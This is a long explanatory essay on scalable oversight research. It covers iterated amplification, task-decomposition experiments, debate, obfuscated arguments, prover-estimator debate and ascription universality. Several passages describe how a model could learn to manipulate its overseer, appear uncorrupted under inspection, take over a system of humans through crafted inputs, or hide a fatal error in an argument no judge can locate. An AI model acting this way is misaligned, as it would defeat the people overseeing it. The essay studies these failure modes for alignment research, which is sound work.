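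Small inputs may not provide the security either. The forum user eric_langlois, who won $3,000, argued that a system of people who pass messages they can't read can probably carry out any computation. Even if each person is safe, an input to the whole system might act as a program and take it over. He compared this to a known hacking method in which the attacker strings together fragments of code already on the machine instead of adding new code. He also credited Saunders with the point that people who see less may be worse at noticing an attack.

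Saunders became more nervous about the approach. The version of IDA that Christiano considered most likely to succeed has small inputs, and people would have to solve difficult problems in philosophy and task decomposition before training could start. Readers who find IDA plausible because they imagine intelligent people with a day to think may feel reassured that Christiano agrees, when he has a different version in mind. The large-input version could be built sooner and would keep more of people's tacit skill, but it would need some other defence against bad inputs. Christiano thought it might be possible to make the final model robust even if the overseer isn't.

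### When the search runs inside amplification

If the overseer does run a search, she has to choose among the results, and her choices train the next model. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique from 2018, describes how this could go wrong without anybody intending harm. The overseer wants a plan, so she starts several copies of the model with different random seeds and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets her approval fastest. After a few rounds, the models may have become extremely good at manipulating her, and she would have to use those same models to find this out. If she looks for signs of corruption, she selects for models that appear uncorrupted, and a corrupt model might do this more easily than an honest one.

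This problem gets worse as good answers become rarer relative to bad answers that look good. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a good plan, and one in 100,000 is a bad plan that the overseer would approve. About 1% of the plans she approves will be bad. If a harder problem has only one good plan in 10 million candidates, and convincing bad plans are as common as before, about 99% of the plans she approves will be bad. To get back to 1%, she would have to judge plans well enough that only one candidate in a billion would fool her. These figures are invented, but they show why creative search, which looks for rare answers, is dangerous in a way that routine work isn't.

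It might seem safer to have the model imitate the overseer than to reward it with her approval. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argued that the two can come to the same thing. Let M₁ be the current model, M₂ its amplified version, and X a possible answer to a question Y. With reward, M₁ proposes an answer and the training procedure adjusts the network by an amount proportional to

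M₂("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇ log *p*(X),

where *p*(X) is the probability that M₁ gives that answer. The second factor is the direction of adjustment that makes X more likely, so the answers M₂ rates highly gain the most. In the imitation version, M₂ rates many sampled answers and M₁ learns to give the best of them. With perfect distillation and unlimited computing power, both versions end up giving the answer that M₂ rates highest, even if it has that rating only because M₂ has made a mistake.

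Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the second procedure isn't imitation. If M₂ searches only a little as a precaution, a model that imitates M₂ should also search only a little. William_S replied that he meant a version in which the overseer may do anything, including a full search. Someone could tell her to search less, but then somebody has to work out how to limit the search safely and keep the system capable. Both points seem right to me, so imitation protects the system only to the extent that the overseer limits her search.

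Wei Dai also asked whether long training would eventually find an answer that exploits a weakness in M₂, and then make that answer increasingly likely. William_S agreed that it would, under imitation as well as reward, unless M₂ is robust. He hoped that M₂ could examine each answer more thoroughly as the number of samples grows, or reject many answers that are probably fine to avoid accepting a bad one. He said nobody had yet achieved either.

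Wei Dai suggested quantilisation, which means choosing at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of answers instead of always taking the top one. This makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original sample. In the example above, the convincing bad plans would go from one in 100,000 to at most one in 1,000. The same limit applies to the good plans for the hard problem, which would go from one in 10 million to at most one in 100,000, so the system would almost never find them.

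Another option is to restrict where candidates come from. *Amplification Discussion Notes*, a summary of an online chat between Christiano, Wei Dai, Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller, includes Christiano's ideas for sampling the kinds of solution a person might think of. The system could use a random human example or find an analogy to an example it already has. These candidates are less likely to be traps, but also less likely to go beyond what people would have thought of.

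Stuhlmüller, who ran the research organisation Ought, asked Christiano how amplification could use concepts that the overseer doesn't have. Christiano gave the example of elegance in mathematics. The system could search over many candidate concepts and keep one that gives higher scores to successful lines of inquiry. The overseer would also check that she is happy with what else the system infers from calling a proof elegant. Stuhlmüller asked what she would do if she also had no concept of a proof or an inquiry and had to get those the same way. Christiano had no general answer. His method lets amplification use a concept that nobody understands, provided somebody can judge its effects. Each further layer of unfamiliar concepts makes those effects harder to judge.

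### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought amplification ran into trouble even before any search. In 2018 he published a long criticism of it with Christiano's replies inserted. He imagined agents who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a system of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He chose this method because he could think of no everyday counterpart to it, whereas second derivatives have one in acceleration.

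The puzzle resembles Christiano's relativity textbook, but Yudkowsky ruled out one solution in advance. In that solution, the agents follow simple rules for moving symbols around, and the symbols make up a program that is itself a powerful AI. The system would then understand the mathematics without the agents understanding it. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing the language. Just as the man's taste in food doesn't influence what the room orders from a restaurant, the agents' good intentions can't guide the system if the agents don't know what its thoughts are about.

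This bears on whether some policies can't be broken into human-sized steps. Taken literally, they all can, since people could do a neural network's arithmetic one operation at a time, but people may be unable to follow the reasons why the result is good. Doing the arithmetic is enough to match an unaligned system's performance (with a ridiculous amount of work), but safety requires steps that let people follow the reasons. It's also hard to show that an ability has no explanation people could follow. Researchers have since taught chess grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts, so a skill that nobody understands when it first appears may become teachable later.

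Yudkowsky doubted that spoken reasoning is ever complete. In another discussion that year, he described a person who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it, and said such a person would lack general intelligence within any reasonable amount of time. An overseer would therefore have to inspect steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and he saw no advantage in having a human inspect that step. He thought anyone who knew how to check it for safety could use that knowledge to build a safe AI directly.

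Christiano agreed that a system built from aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned. He argued that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents can still carry out an unaligned search together, and that this would put him "back to square one".

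Yudkowsky also questioned whether the loop would keep improving. Suppose a Go-playing network chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to go straight to the first one's later state saves time, but the pair can't get past that limit without outside information about who won. Christiano granted that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes, but he didn't consider this a strong objection. He expected that even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

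The sharpest exchange was about hidden behavior that tests miss. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem, because the output would have only the properties of the human's own work. But he expected exact imitation to require an AI more capable than the people it imitates, and therefore already dangerous.

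Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He proposed to have a smarter agent oversee a weaker one and examine its reasoning, perhaps through a second model that shares the weaker agent's weights and generates explanations. Separate work would identify situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. His answer to the dilemma therefore depends on inspecting how an opaque search reached its result, as well as the result itself.

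Yudkowsky and Christiano were surprisingly close on how much slowdown they would accept. Yudkowsky said he would be interested in a scheme that ran about 20 times slower than its rivals, while Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other about the one-day agents. Christiano suspected that amplification could already do things he considered harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He attributed the dispute to different intuitions about how far thinking can be divided up, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results and running the experiments.

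## Tests of how far decomposition reaches

Experiments on dividing up thinking began that same year. Their relevance to the objection from search depends on who worked out how to divide the task. An experimenter who already has a recipe for a task can show that a model can follow it, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky doubted that. They disagreed about tasks for which nobody has a recipe.

### Splits supplied in advance

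For their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose five kinds of puzzle that a program can solve. In one of them, the model gets a table σ that reshuffles 64 items, and has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 reshuffles. The hand-written algorithm that took the person's place roughly halves the number each time:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

To find an item's position after 13 reshuffles, the algorithm splits the problem into two sub-questions, where the item is after 6 reshuffles and where an item starting from there would be after 6 more. It then looks up the last move in the table. The model first learns to answer questions about two or three reshuffles, which takes only look-ups, and then uses those answers to learn longer sequences.

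As a baseline, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with a modest slowdown at worst, and needed about twice as much computation per question. The baseline required tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called the splitting algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. Christiano and colleagues expect that showing a model how to split a realistic task will also take much less work than supplying the answers. But they say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split such tasks.

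Another puzzle is to find the shortest route between two points in a network, and here the decomposition works more like a search. The algorithm queries the model for the first stop on the route. It gets a second candidate by querying again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, then queries the model about distances and keeps whichever stop seems closer. The model starts by guessing and improves because the algorithm keeps the better guesses. Nobody shows the model a good route, but whoever wrote the algorithm had to know to compare distances.

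Ought, the organisation that Stuhlmüller ran, tested people instead of programs. In an experiment it described in 2020, the researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. The participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed so much that the method was unreliable even for arguments of a few steps. The researchers had also split the arguments into steps themselves, so no participant had to work out how to break down an unfamiliar problem.

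In 2021 OpenAI split whole books mechanically into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. This let people judge each small step without reading everything. Readers who knew the book gave the best model's summary 6 out of 7 only 5% of the time, and 5 out of 7 another 15% of the time. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. A fixed split can lose a theme that no single passage makes plain. If the first summaries leave the theme out, later ones can't recover it, because they are made only from earlier summaries.

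Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models writing out the whole solution by themselves had managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

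Meyerson and colleagues made separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly.

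If each call is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the chance of getting through *s* steps with a required lead of *k* votes is

P = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

A model that makes one error in 1,000 calls has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle if the required lead is one vote. With a lead of two the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so this kind of reliability takes fairly little extra computation. But voting only works if the model usually gets each step right, because otherwise more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Even in this very uniform puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

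Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split up this way, or can be but the split is too hard to find. Hubinger had raised a similar possibility in 2020, that trees of people might be unable to reproduce flashes of insight. In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues also had models propose splits and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying long numbers, though schoolchildren already learn how to split up that task.

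### Splits chosen by the model

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to divide the work. The system stores a long text in a programming environment instead of feeding it all to the model. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it and calls further models on the pieces. Because the code can contain loops, a few lines can launch thousands of calls. In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces.

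The table gives scores out of 100 on four tasks. CodeQA has questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered across 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the system must classify almost every line of a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find pairs of entries that meet some condition. "No calls" means GPT-5 could run code on the stored text but couldn't call other models. The last three columns allow one, two or three levels of calls.

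| Task | GPT-5 alone | No calls | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement comes from keeping the text outside the model, since it appears even when GPT-5 cannot delegate. Some of these texts were too long for GPT-5 to read at all. Delegation matters much more on the last two tasks. The results also vary by model. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, one level of calls lowered the CodeQA score from 66 to 56. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so its scores are imprecise.

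GPT-5 had to find the split itself, which makes this a better test of the objection than the Towers of Hanoi. But a competent programmer would see at once that a long list can be classified entry by entry. The comparison is also with the same model working alone, not with a model trained on results for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues did find that skill at delegating can transfer. They trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one directing such a system, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the examples came from unrelated subjects. In IDA, the second model, which learns to do the person's part of the work, would need the same skill.

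The best way to split a task may also depend on who solves the pieces. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) compares two splitters on tasks where a system must infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One splitter was trained without regard to the solver, and the other learned from whether the solver succeeded with its subgoals. The solver-aware splitter agreed less often with the reference subgoals, but it led to more correct programs on two of three benchmarks and did equally well on the third. It also solved some tasks on which the reference subgoals failed. In a test with a language model that already solved 28% of the tasks, ordinary further training raised the figure to 30.5%, and solver-aware training to 34.5%.

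This is awkward for IDA, where the person's judgment is supposed to guide the splitting, because a splitter that learns from results may itself be a policy that nobody understands. A programmer can at least run the finished program on the examples, but an overseer with a question whose answer nobody can check can rely only on the subanswers.

### Answering in pieces or all at once

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the experiment most like a round of IDA. A model answers the components of a problem, a fixed rule combines its answers into a label for the whole problem, and the model then trains on these labels until it can answer the whole problem in one go. The paper compares this final model with the original model answering piece by piece.

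When the rule always holds, answering piece by piece is usually more accurate than using the final model. In one task, the original model already got 118 of 119 single commands right, so little remained except to combine them. When the rule sometimes fails, the final model is more accurate. For example, a rule might add long numbers in two-digit blocks and ignore carries between them. For 2314 + 4152, the blocks give 64 and 66, and 6466 is correct. For 2374 + 4152, the right-hand blocks add up to 126, so the rule loses the carry and gives 6426 instead of 6526. Working in blocks, the original model was right on almost exactly the sums that had no carry between blocks. With the help of a filter, the final model learned to handle cases where the rule fails.

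Christiano and colleagues had hoped that distillation would work like this. The example is small, and the experimenters already had a rule that worked for most cases. But it is evidence against the idea that a model trained on decomposed answers must inherit every limit of the decomposition.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) shows that a good split can remove much of a task's difficulty for a small model. The model, with half a billion parameters, had to turn requests into well-formed operations on labelled items. It succeeded on none of the requests that needed several operations. When the surrounding software supplied the parts of each operation and asked the model smaller questions, it succeeded on 85% without further training. It chose the right operation as often as eight larger models, including Anthropic's most capable ones. However, the whole system depended on the labels, and the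 work of writing them did not decompose. A human wrote them, and so had already done the part of the task that takes the most understanding.

These experiments show that splitting a task works well when the model can solve the pieces, but the experimenters could confirm this by looking up the right answers. None of the experiments shows amplification acquiring an ability that nobody knew how to break down.

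### An error that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what can happen when nobody has the answers. They had been testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. Two debaters argued about a physics problem, such as the motion of a ball on a string, in front of a judge who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater supported an answer with several claims, and the opponent objected. One disputed claim then became the subject of the next round, and this continued until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle.

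Dishonest debaters could at first dodge questions, or use an ambiguous term and decide later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano closed this loophole with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither the judge nor either debater can find.

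A construction from formal logic shows how a single error can hide. Let F be false, and let a dishonest debater defend it. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one claim is wrong, but nobody can say which without knowing about A. She can then defend any claim X in much the same way, by picking another unsettled statement B and claiming

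- B ⇒ X
- (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X

When X is true, both of these claims are true. When X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of claims but leaves the number of false ones unchanged. After twelve rounds, the argument rests on 2¹² = 4,096 claims that jointly imply F, and only one of them is false.

The honest debater knows that F is false, but to expose the error he must choose the faulty half twelve times in a row. If he guesses each time, he succeeds on average once in 4,096 attempts. A judge who checks 100 of the claims at random has a 2.4% chance of finding the false one. A sound argument of the same length can look the same to the judge, because in both cases one debater says that all the steps hold, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks turns out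 to be fine.

In ordinary language, a dishonest debater can pick subclaims that sound relevant but would be about 50% likely to be true even if her answer were wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, she could build an argument from such subclaims for every physics question they were studying. But their evidence was a set of examples. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

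Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. A debater who insists that the number is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it. If her opponent could always say which claim was false, he could find the factors in about a thousand steps and break the encryption that relies on such numbers. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would really defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing, so failing to find a factor doesn't show that the number is prime. They saw no similar way for a judge to spot the problem in the physics arguments. Honest debaters could also need long chains of claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim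 before the honest side would win.

This undercut a hope raised by a 2018 proof. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions for which a debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length that a fast judge can verify, using random spot checks if needed.

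### The same error in amplification

Debate has a dishonest side by design. Barnes pointed out that amplification has an equivalent weakness, because a decomposition can include questions the model can't answer.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether F is true, and her copies of A split the question into the 4,096 claims. A's best guess is that every claim is true, and it is right about 4,095 of them, an accuracy of 99.98%. The overseer concludes from these answers that F is true, so A' learns the wrong answer even though every copy gave its best guess. Voting worked well for the Towers of Hanoi, but it wouldn't help here, because every copy would accept the false claim for the same reason.

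The overseer could instead ask A for probabilities. If A gives each claim a 1 in 4,096 chance of being wrong and she treats these chances as independent, she will calculate a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. She will get the same 37% for a sound argument if A is equally unsure about its steps. Barnes argued that the only general way to tell the two trees apart is to unpack both completely, which nobody can do and which IDA was designed to avoid.

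This affects competitiveness as well as safety. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. An unaligned system can act on such knowledge, while an overseer who accepts only what she can verify would have to do without it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify.

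### Writing out the whole argument

In the discussion of the physics debates, a reader suggested that both sides first write down their full arguments in language the judge can follow, then quote weak passages from each other. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed doubly-efficient debate, a formal method with the same strengths and limits. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses how this method relates to the problem Barnes and Christiano had found.

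The method requires that a complete argument exists, that the debaters are able to write it out, and that an honest debater can predict how the judge would rule on any single step. The judge then needs to check only the points where the debaters disagree. Under these assumptions, an honest debater can always win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more.

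Every line of an argument must now be one the judge could check, so the argument can no longer end in claims that nobody can settle. If the conclusion is false, at least one line is false, and an honest debater who checks the lines in order will find it. A machine can easily check 4,096 lines. A debater who says that the 2,048-bit number is prime would have to rule out its possible factors one at a time, which would take more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe. Her opponent needs only to run the quick test and write out the proof that it works.

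The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that debaters can't skip the parts nobody disputes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a software project. In a recursive debate, a second AI could challenge one function, then one line, then the version of one library, and a person could settle that last point quickly. In doubly-efficient debate, the first AI would have to document in advance why every part of the code works.

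### The prover and the estimator

In the same paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to splitting claims but change the second debater's task. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses where to continue.

Suppose the false claim F is broken down into its 4,096 claims over three rounds, with a claim split into 16 subclaims each time. Alice says F is true, and Bob gives it a probability of zero. She offers 16 subclaims that together imply F. Bob replies that exactly one of them is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, with a chance of 1/16. This agrees with his first answer, so Alice earns nothing for catching an inconsistency. She picks one subclaim and splits it into 16 more, and Bob gives each a 1/256 chance of being false. After one more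 round they reach a claim that the judge can check, and Bob gives it a 1/4,096 chance of being false.

Alice can now bet that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she bets that the claim is more certain than he says, she wins 1/4,096 of a point when it is true. She loses 4,095/4,096 of a point when it is false, which happens one time in 4,096, so her average gain is zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, and an obfuscated argument works because she doesn't.

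Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who limits her average reward to an amount proportional to how often her answers are correct, plus a small error. This holds even if her arguments are obfuscated. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. The factor is only 64 for two subclaims but about 280 trillion for the 16 in the example, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, which could take exponential computation to obtain. It shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would still have to find one by training.

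An honest Alice needs a way to win too. If her claim follows from 16 true subclaims and needs all of them, Bob can say that one of them is false and that each has a 1/16 chance of being the one. Each estimate is off by just 1/16, yet together they make her conclusion certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the decomposition correctly, and the decomposition must be stable. It is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

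when each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

The argument with 16 necessary steps has a ρ of 16, because a 1/16 chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. A conclusion that rests on a majority of the evidence is much more stable. Suppose 80 out of 120 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn 20 of those 80 to remove the majority. If the 20 are chosen at random, each of the 80 has a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 with 1,200 studies, as long as two-thirds of them favour the drug.

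An earlier version of the paper stated the condition in its definition in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Stability determines how quickly the debaters can learn. In an ordinary recursive debate with three rounds of 16 subclaims each, if Bob picked subclaims at random, it would take about 4,096 debates to catch one hidden flaw. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, it would take about 4³ = 64. With a ρ of 16, the number is again 4,096, so the method doesn't speed up learning for long proofs in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

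If both assumptions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. For 95% accuracy with a ρ of 4 and three rounds, each can fail on only about one question in 25,600, which is very demanding for questions people ask in ordinary language.

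The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is the safe choice, but it makes aligned systems less competitive. If every argument a model can give for a true conclusion is unstable, an aligned system trained this way gets no credit for the conclusion, while an unaligned system can still use it.

### Whether learned knowledge meets the conditions

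Barnes and Christiano distinguish two ways of knowing something, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate and amplification were mainly designed for the first. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be clean, simply because she has solved hundreds of similar problems. She could be right without an argument to offer a judge.

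Knowledge of this kind is probably fairly stable. A model that recognises a disease in a scan may combine hundreds of faint cues, and its conclusion may hold even if several of them are wrong, just as the conclusion that the drug works can survive a few flawed studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that knowledge from noisy evidence will tend to be stable, though they leave open which problems have stable decompositions.

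The other assumption looks harder to satisfy. Alice must be able to break her conclusion into subclaims, answer them all correctly and end with claims a person can judge. The model could argue that most earlier scans with a certain pattern came from patients who had the disease, and that argument would be quite stable. But someone has to check whether each of those scans contains the pattern. If the pattern is a combination of cues that no one has a word for, the judge can't check it, and the model may have no simpler claims to offer instead.

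There is little evidence on how often this happens. Experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, gave some signs that debate improves judgments on standard datasets, but they predate the stability condition and so couldn't test it. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list training language models with their method as future work. They also leave open what to do when human judges make systematic mistakes and when debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for knowledge debate can't verify, people would need some way to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking each conclusion by argument.

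## Knowing everything an opaque computation knows

An overseer who knew everything that her model knew wouldn't have to check each of its conclusions by argument. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) proposed a preliminary definition of this property, which he called ascription universality. A question-answerer has it if it is better informed than any sufficiently simpler computation, whatever beliefs an observer might reasonably ascribe to that computation. He believed that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the idealised tree of people, is universal in this sense.

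### Asking the answerer and interpreting the computation

The definition compares A, a question-answerer such as HCH or a debate with a human judge, with C, which can be any computation. Developers find out what A believes by asking it. For example, if they ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes and A answers "probably", they take that as its belief. This method would fail for a liar, or for someone who speaks only Spanish and is asked in English, but developers can only use an overseer whose answers they can take at face value.

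C may not answer questions, so Christiano lists other ways to interpret it. An observer can assume that C is trying to achieve something. If a chess program gives up a pawn, an observer who assumes it is playing to win would presume that it rates the resulting position highly. The observer can also look at how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then in some sense it knows that 113,327 is prime. One part of a program may deserve its own interpretation, and a system that answers differently in English and Spanish may have two sets of beliefs.

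Christiano doesn't choose among these, but requires A to be better informed than C under every reasonable interpretation. An interpretation is reasonable if it doesn't supply the knowledge it attributes to C. Someone could interpret a program that prints "yes" to every question as believing Fermat's last theorem, but that knowledge would come from the interpreter.

No fixed A can know more than every possible computation, so A may grow with C, and Christiano writes it as A[C]. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. He hopes, for example, that for some constant *k*, HCH with perfect optimisation and a budget of *kn* is better informed than the same system with a budget of *n*. In the practical case, A[C] can also study C itself. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate in which the debaters share the network's weights and internal activity throughout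 its training. In both cases, he wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, because an overseer a billion times larger than the model would be no use to a developer with competitors.

### The inspector, the contractor and the mayor

One person can be better informed than another and still be less accurate about some things. Suppose a bridge has a 50% chance of being sound, and two independent tests are each right 80% of the time. An inspector sees both results, a contractor sees only the first, and both reason perfectly. The inspector is better informed, but if the bridge is sound, the second test will still fail it 20% of the time, and her estimate will then be further from the truth than the contractor's.

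Christiano therefore makes the comparison from somebody's point of view. Here it can be the mayor's. She knows how reliable the tests are but hasn't seen the results. In his notation, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² from the viewpoint of 𝔼 if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Each 𝔼 is a rule that gives somebody's best estimate of any quantity. 𝔼¹ is the inspector's, 𝔼² is the contractor's, and 𝔼 with no superscript is the mayor's. X is the quantity to estimate. Here it is 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it isn't, so the best estimate of X is the probability that the bridge is sound. "Bounded" means that X stays within fixed limits. Φ is a piece of information about what the inspector and the contractor believe, and the vertical bar means "given". Φ is nice if, roughly, it is simple to define and specifies only that certain estimates lie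 within certain ranges.

The left side is the mayor's estimate of X once she has the information. The right side is what she then expects the inspector's estimate to be. If both sides are equal for every X and every Φ, nothing she could learn about the two sets of beliefs would make her depart from the inspector's.

By Bayes' rule, one pass raises the probability that the bridge is sound from 0.5 to 0.8. Two passes raise it to

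(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

and a pass with a failure leaves it at 0.5. Suppose the mayor hears that the inspector's estimate is 0.5 and the contractor's is 0.8. She can work out that the bridge passed the first test and failed the second, so her own estimate is 0.5, the same as the inspector's. Or suppose she hears only that the contractor's estimate is 0.8. Then her estimate is 0.8 too. After a pass on the first test, the chance of a pass on the second is 68%, so she expects the inspector's estimate to be 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is again 0.8. The equation holds for any other information of this kind, so the inspector dominates the contractor on the question of the bridge. He doesn't dominate her, because in the first example the mayor abandoned his 0.8.

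Now suppose the inspector sees only the second test. If she and the contractor both say 0.8, the mayor can tell that the bridge passed both tests, and the mayor's estimate is then about 0.94. If either the inspector or the contractor dominated the other, it would be 0.8, so neither does. Similarly, an overseer may know as much as the model overall and still lack the one result that it has.

How someone arrives at an estimate also matters. A clerk who writes 0.94 on a card without looking at any test may happen to match the inspector's estimate, but the mayor has no reason to trust the card.

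A[C] is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] reports dominate any beliefs that a reasonable interpretation ascribes to C.

### A heuristic with nothing but a track record

A can fail this condition even when nobody understands how C works, because a record of accuracy can be reason enough to trust C. Christiano's example is a computation that takes a set of labelled photographs, searches through simple programs for one that labels them well, and runs that program on a new photograph. Suppose the program it found was right about 990 of 1,000 photographs that the search hadn't used. It now outputs "dog", while A, which can't see why the program works, puts the chance of a dog at 50%. Anyone who knows the program's record and sees both answers will put the chance at about 99%. The left side of the equation is about 0.99 and the right side is 0.5, so A doesn't dominate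 C.

A could copy the label, and the definition allows A to rely on a heuristic because it works. But the program may have reached that label by detecting a certain curve in the picture, or by a long chain of deductions about the scene. If the program's record is a good reason to believe these intermediate findings too, A has to know them.

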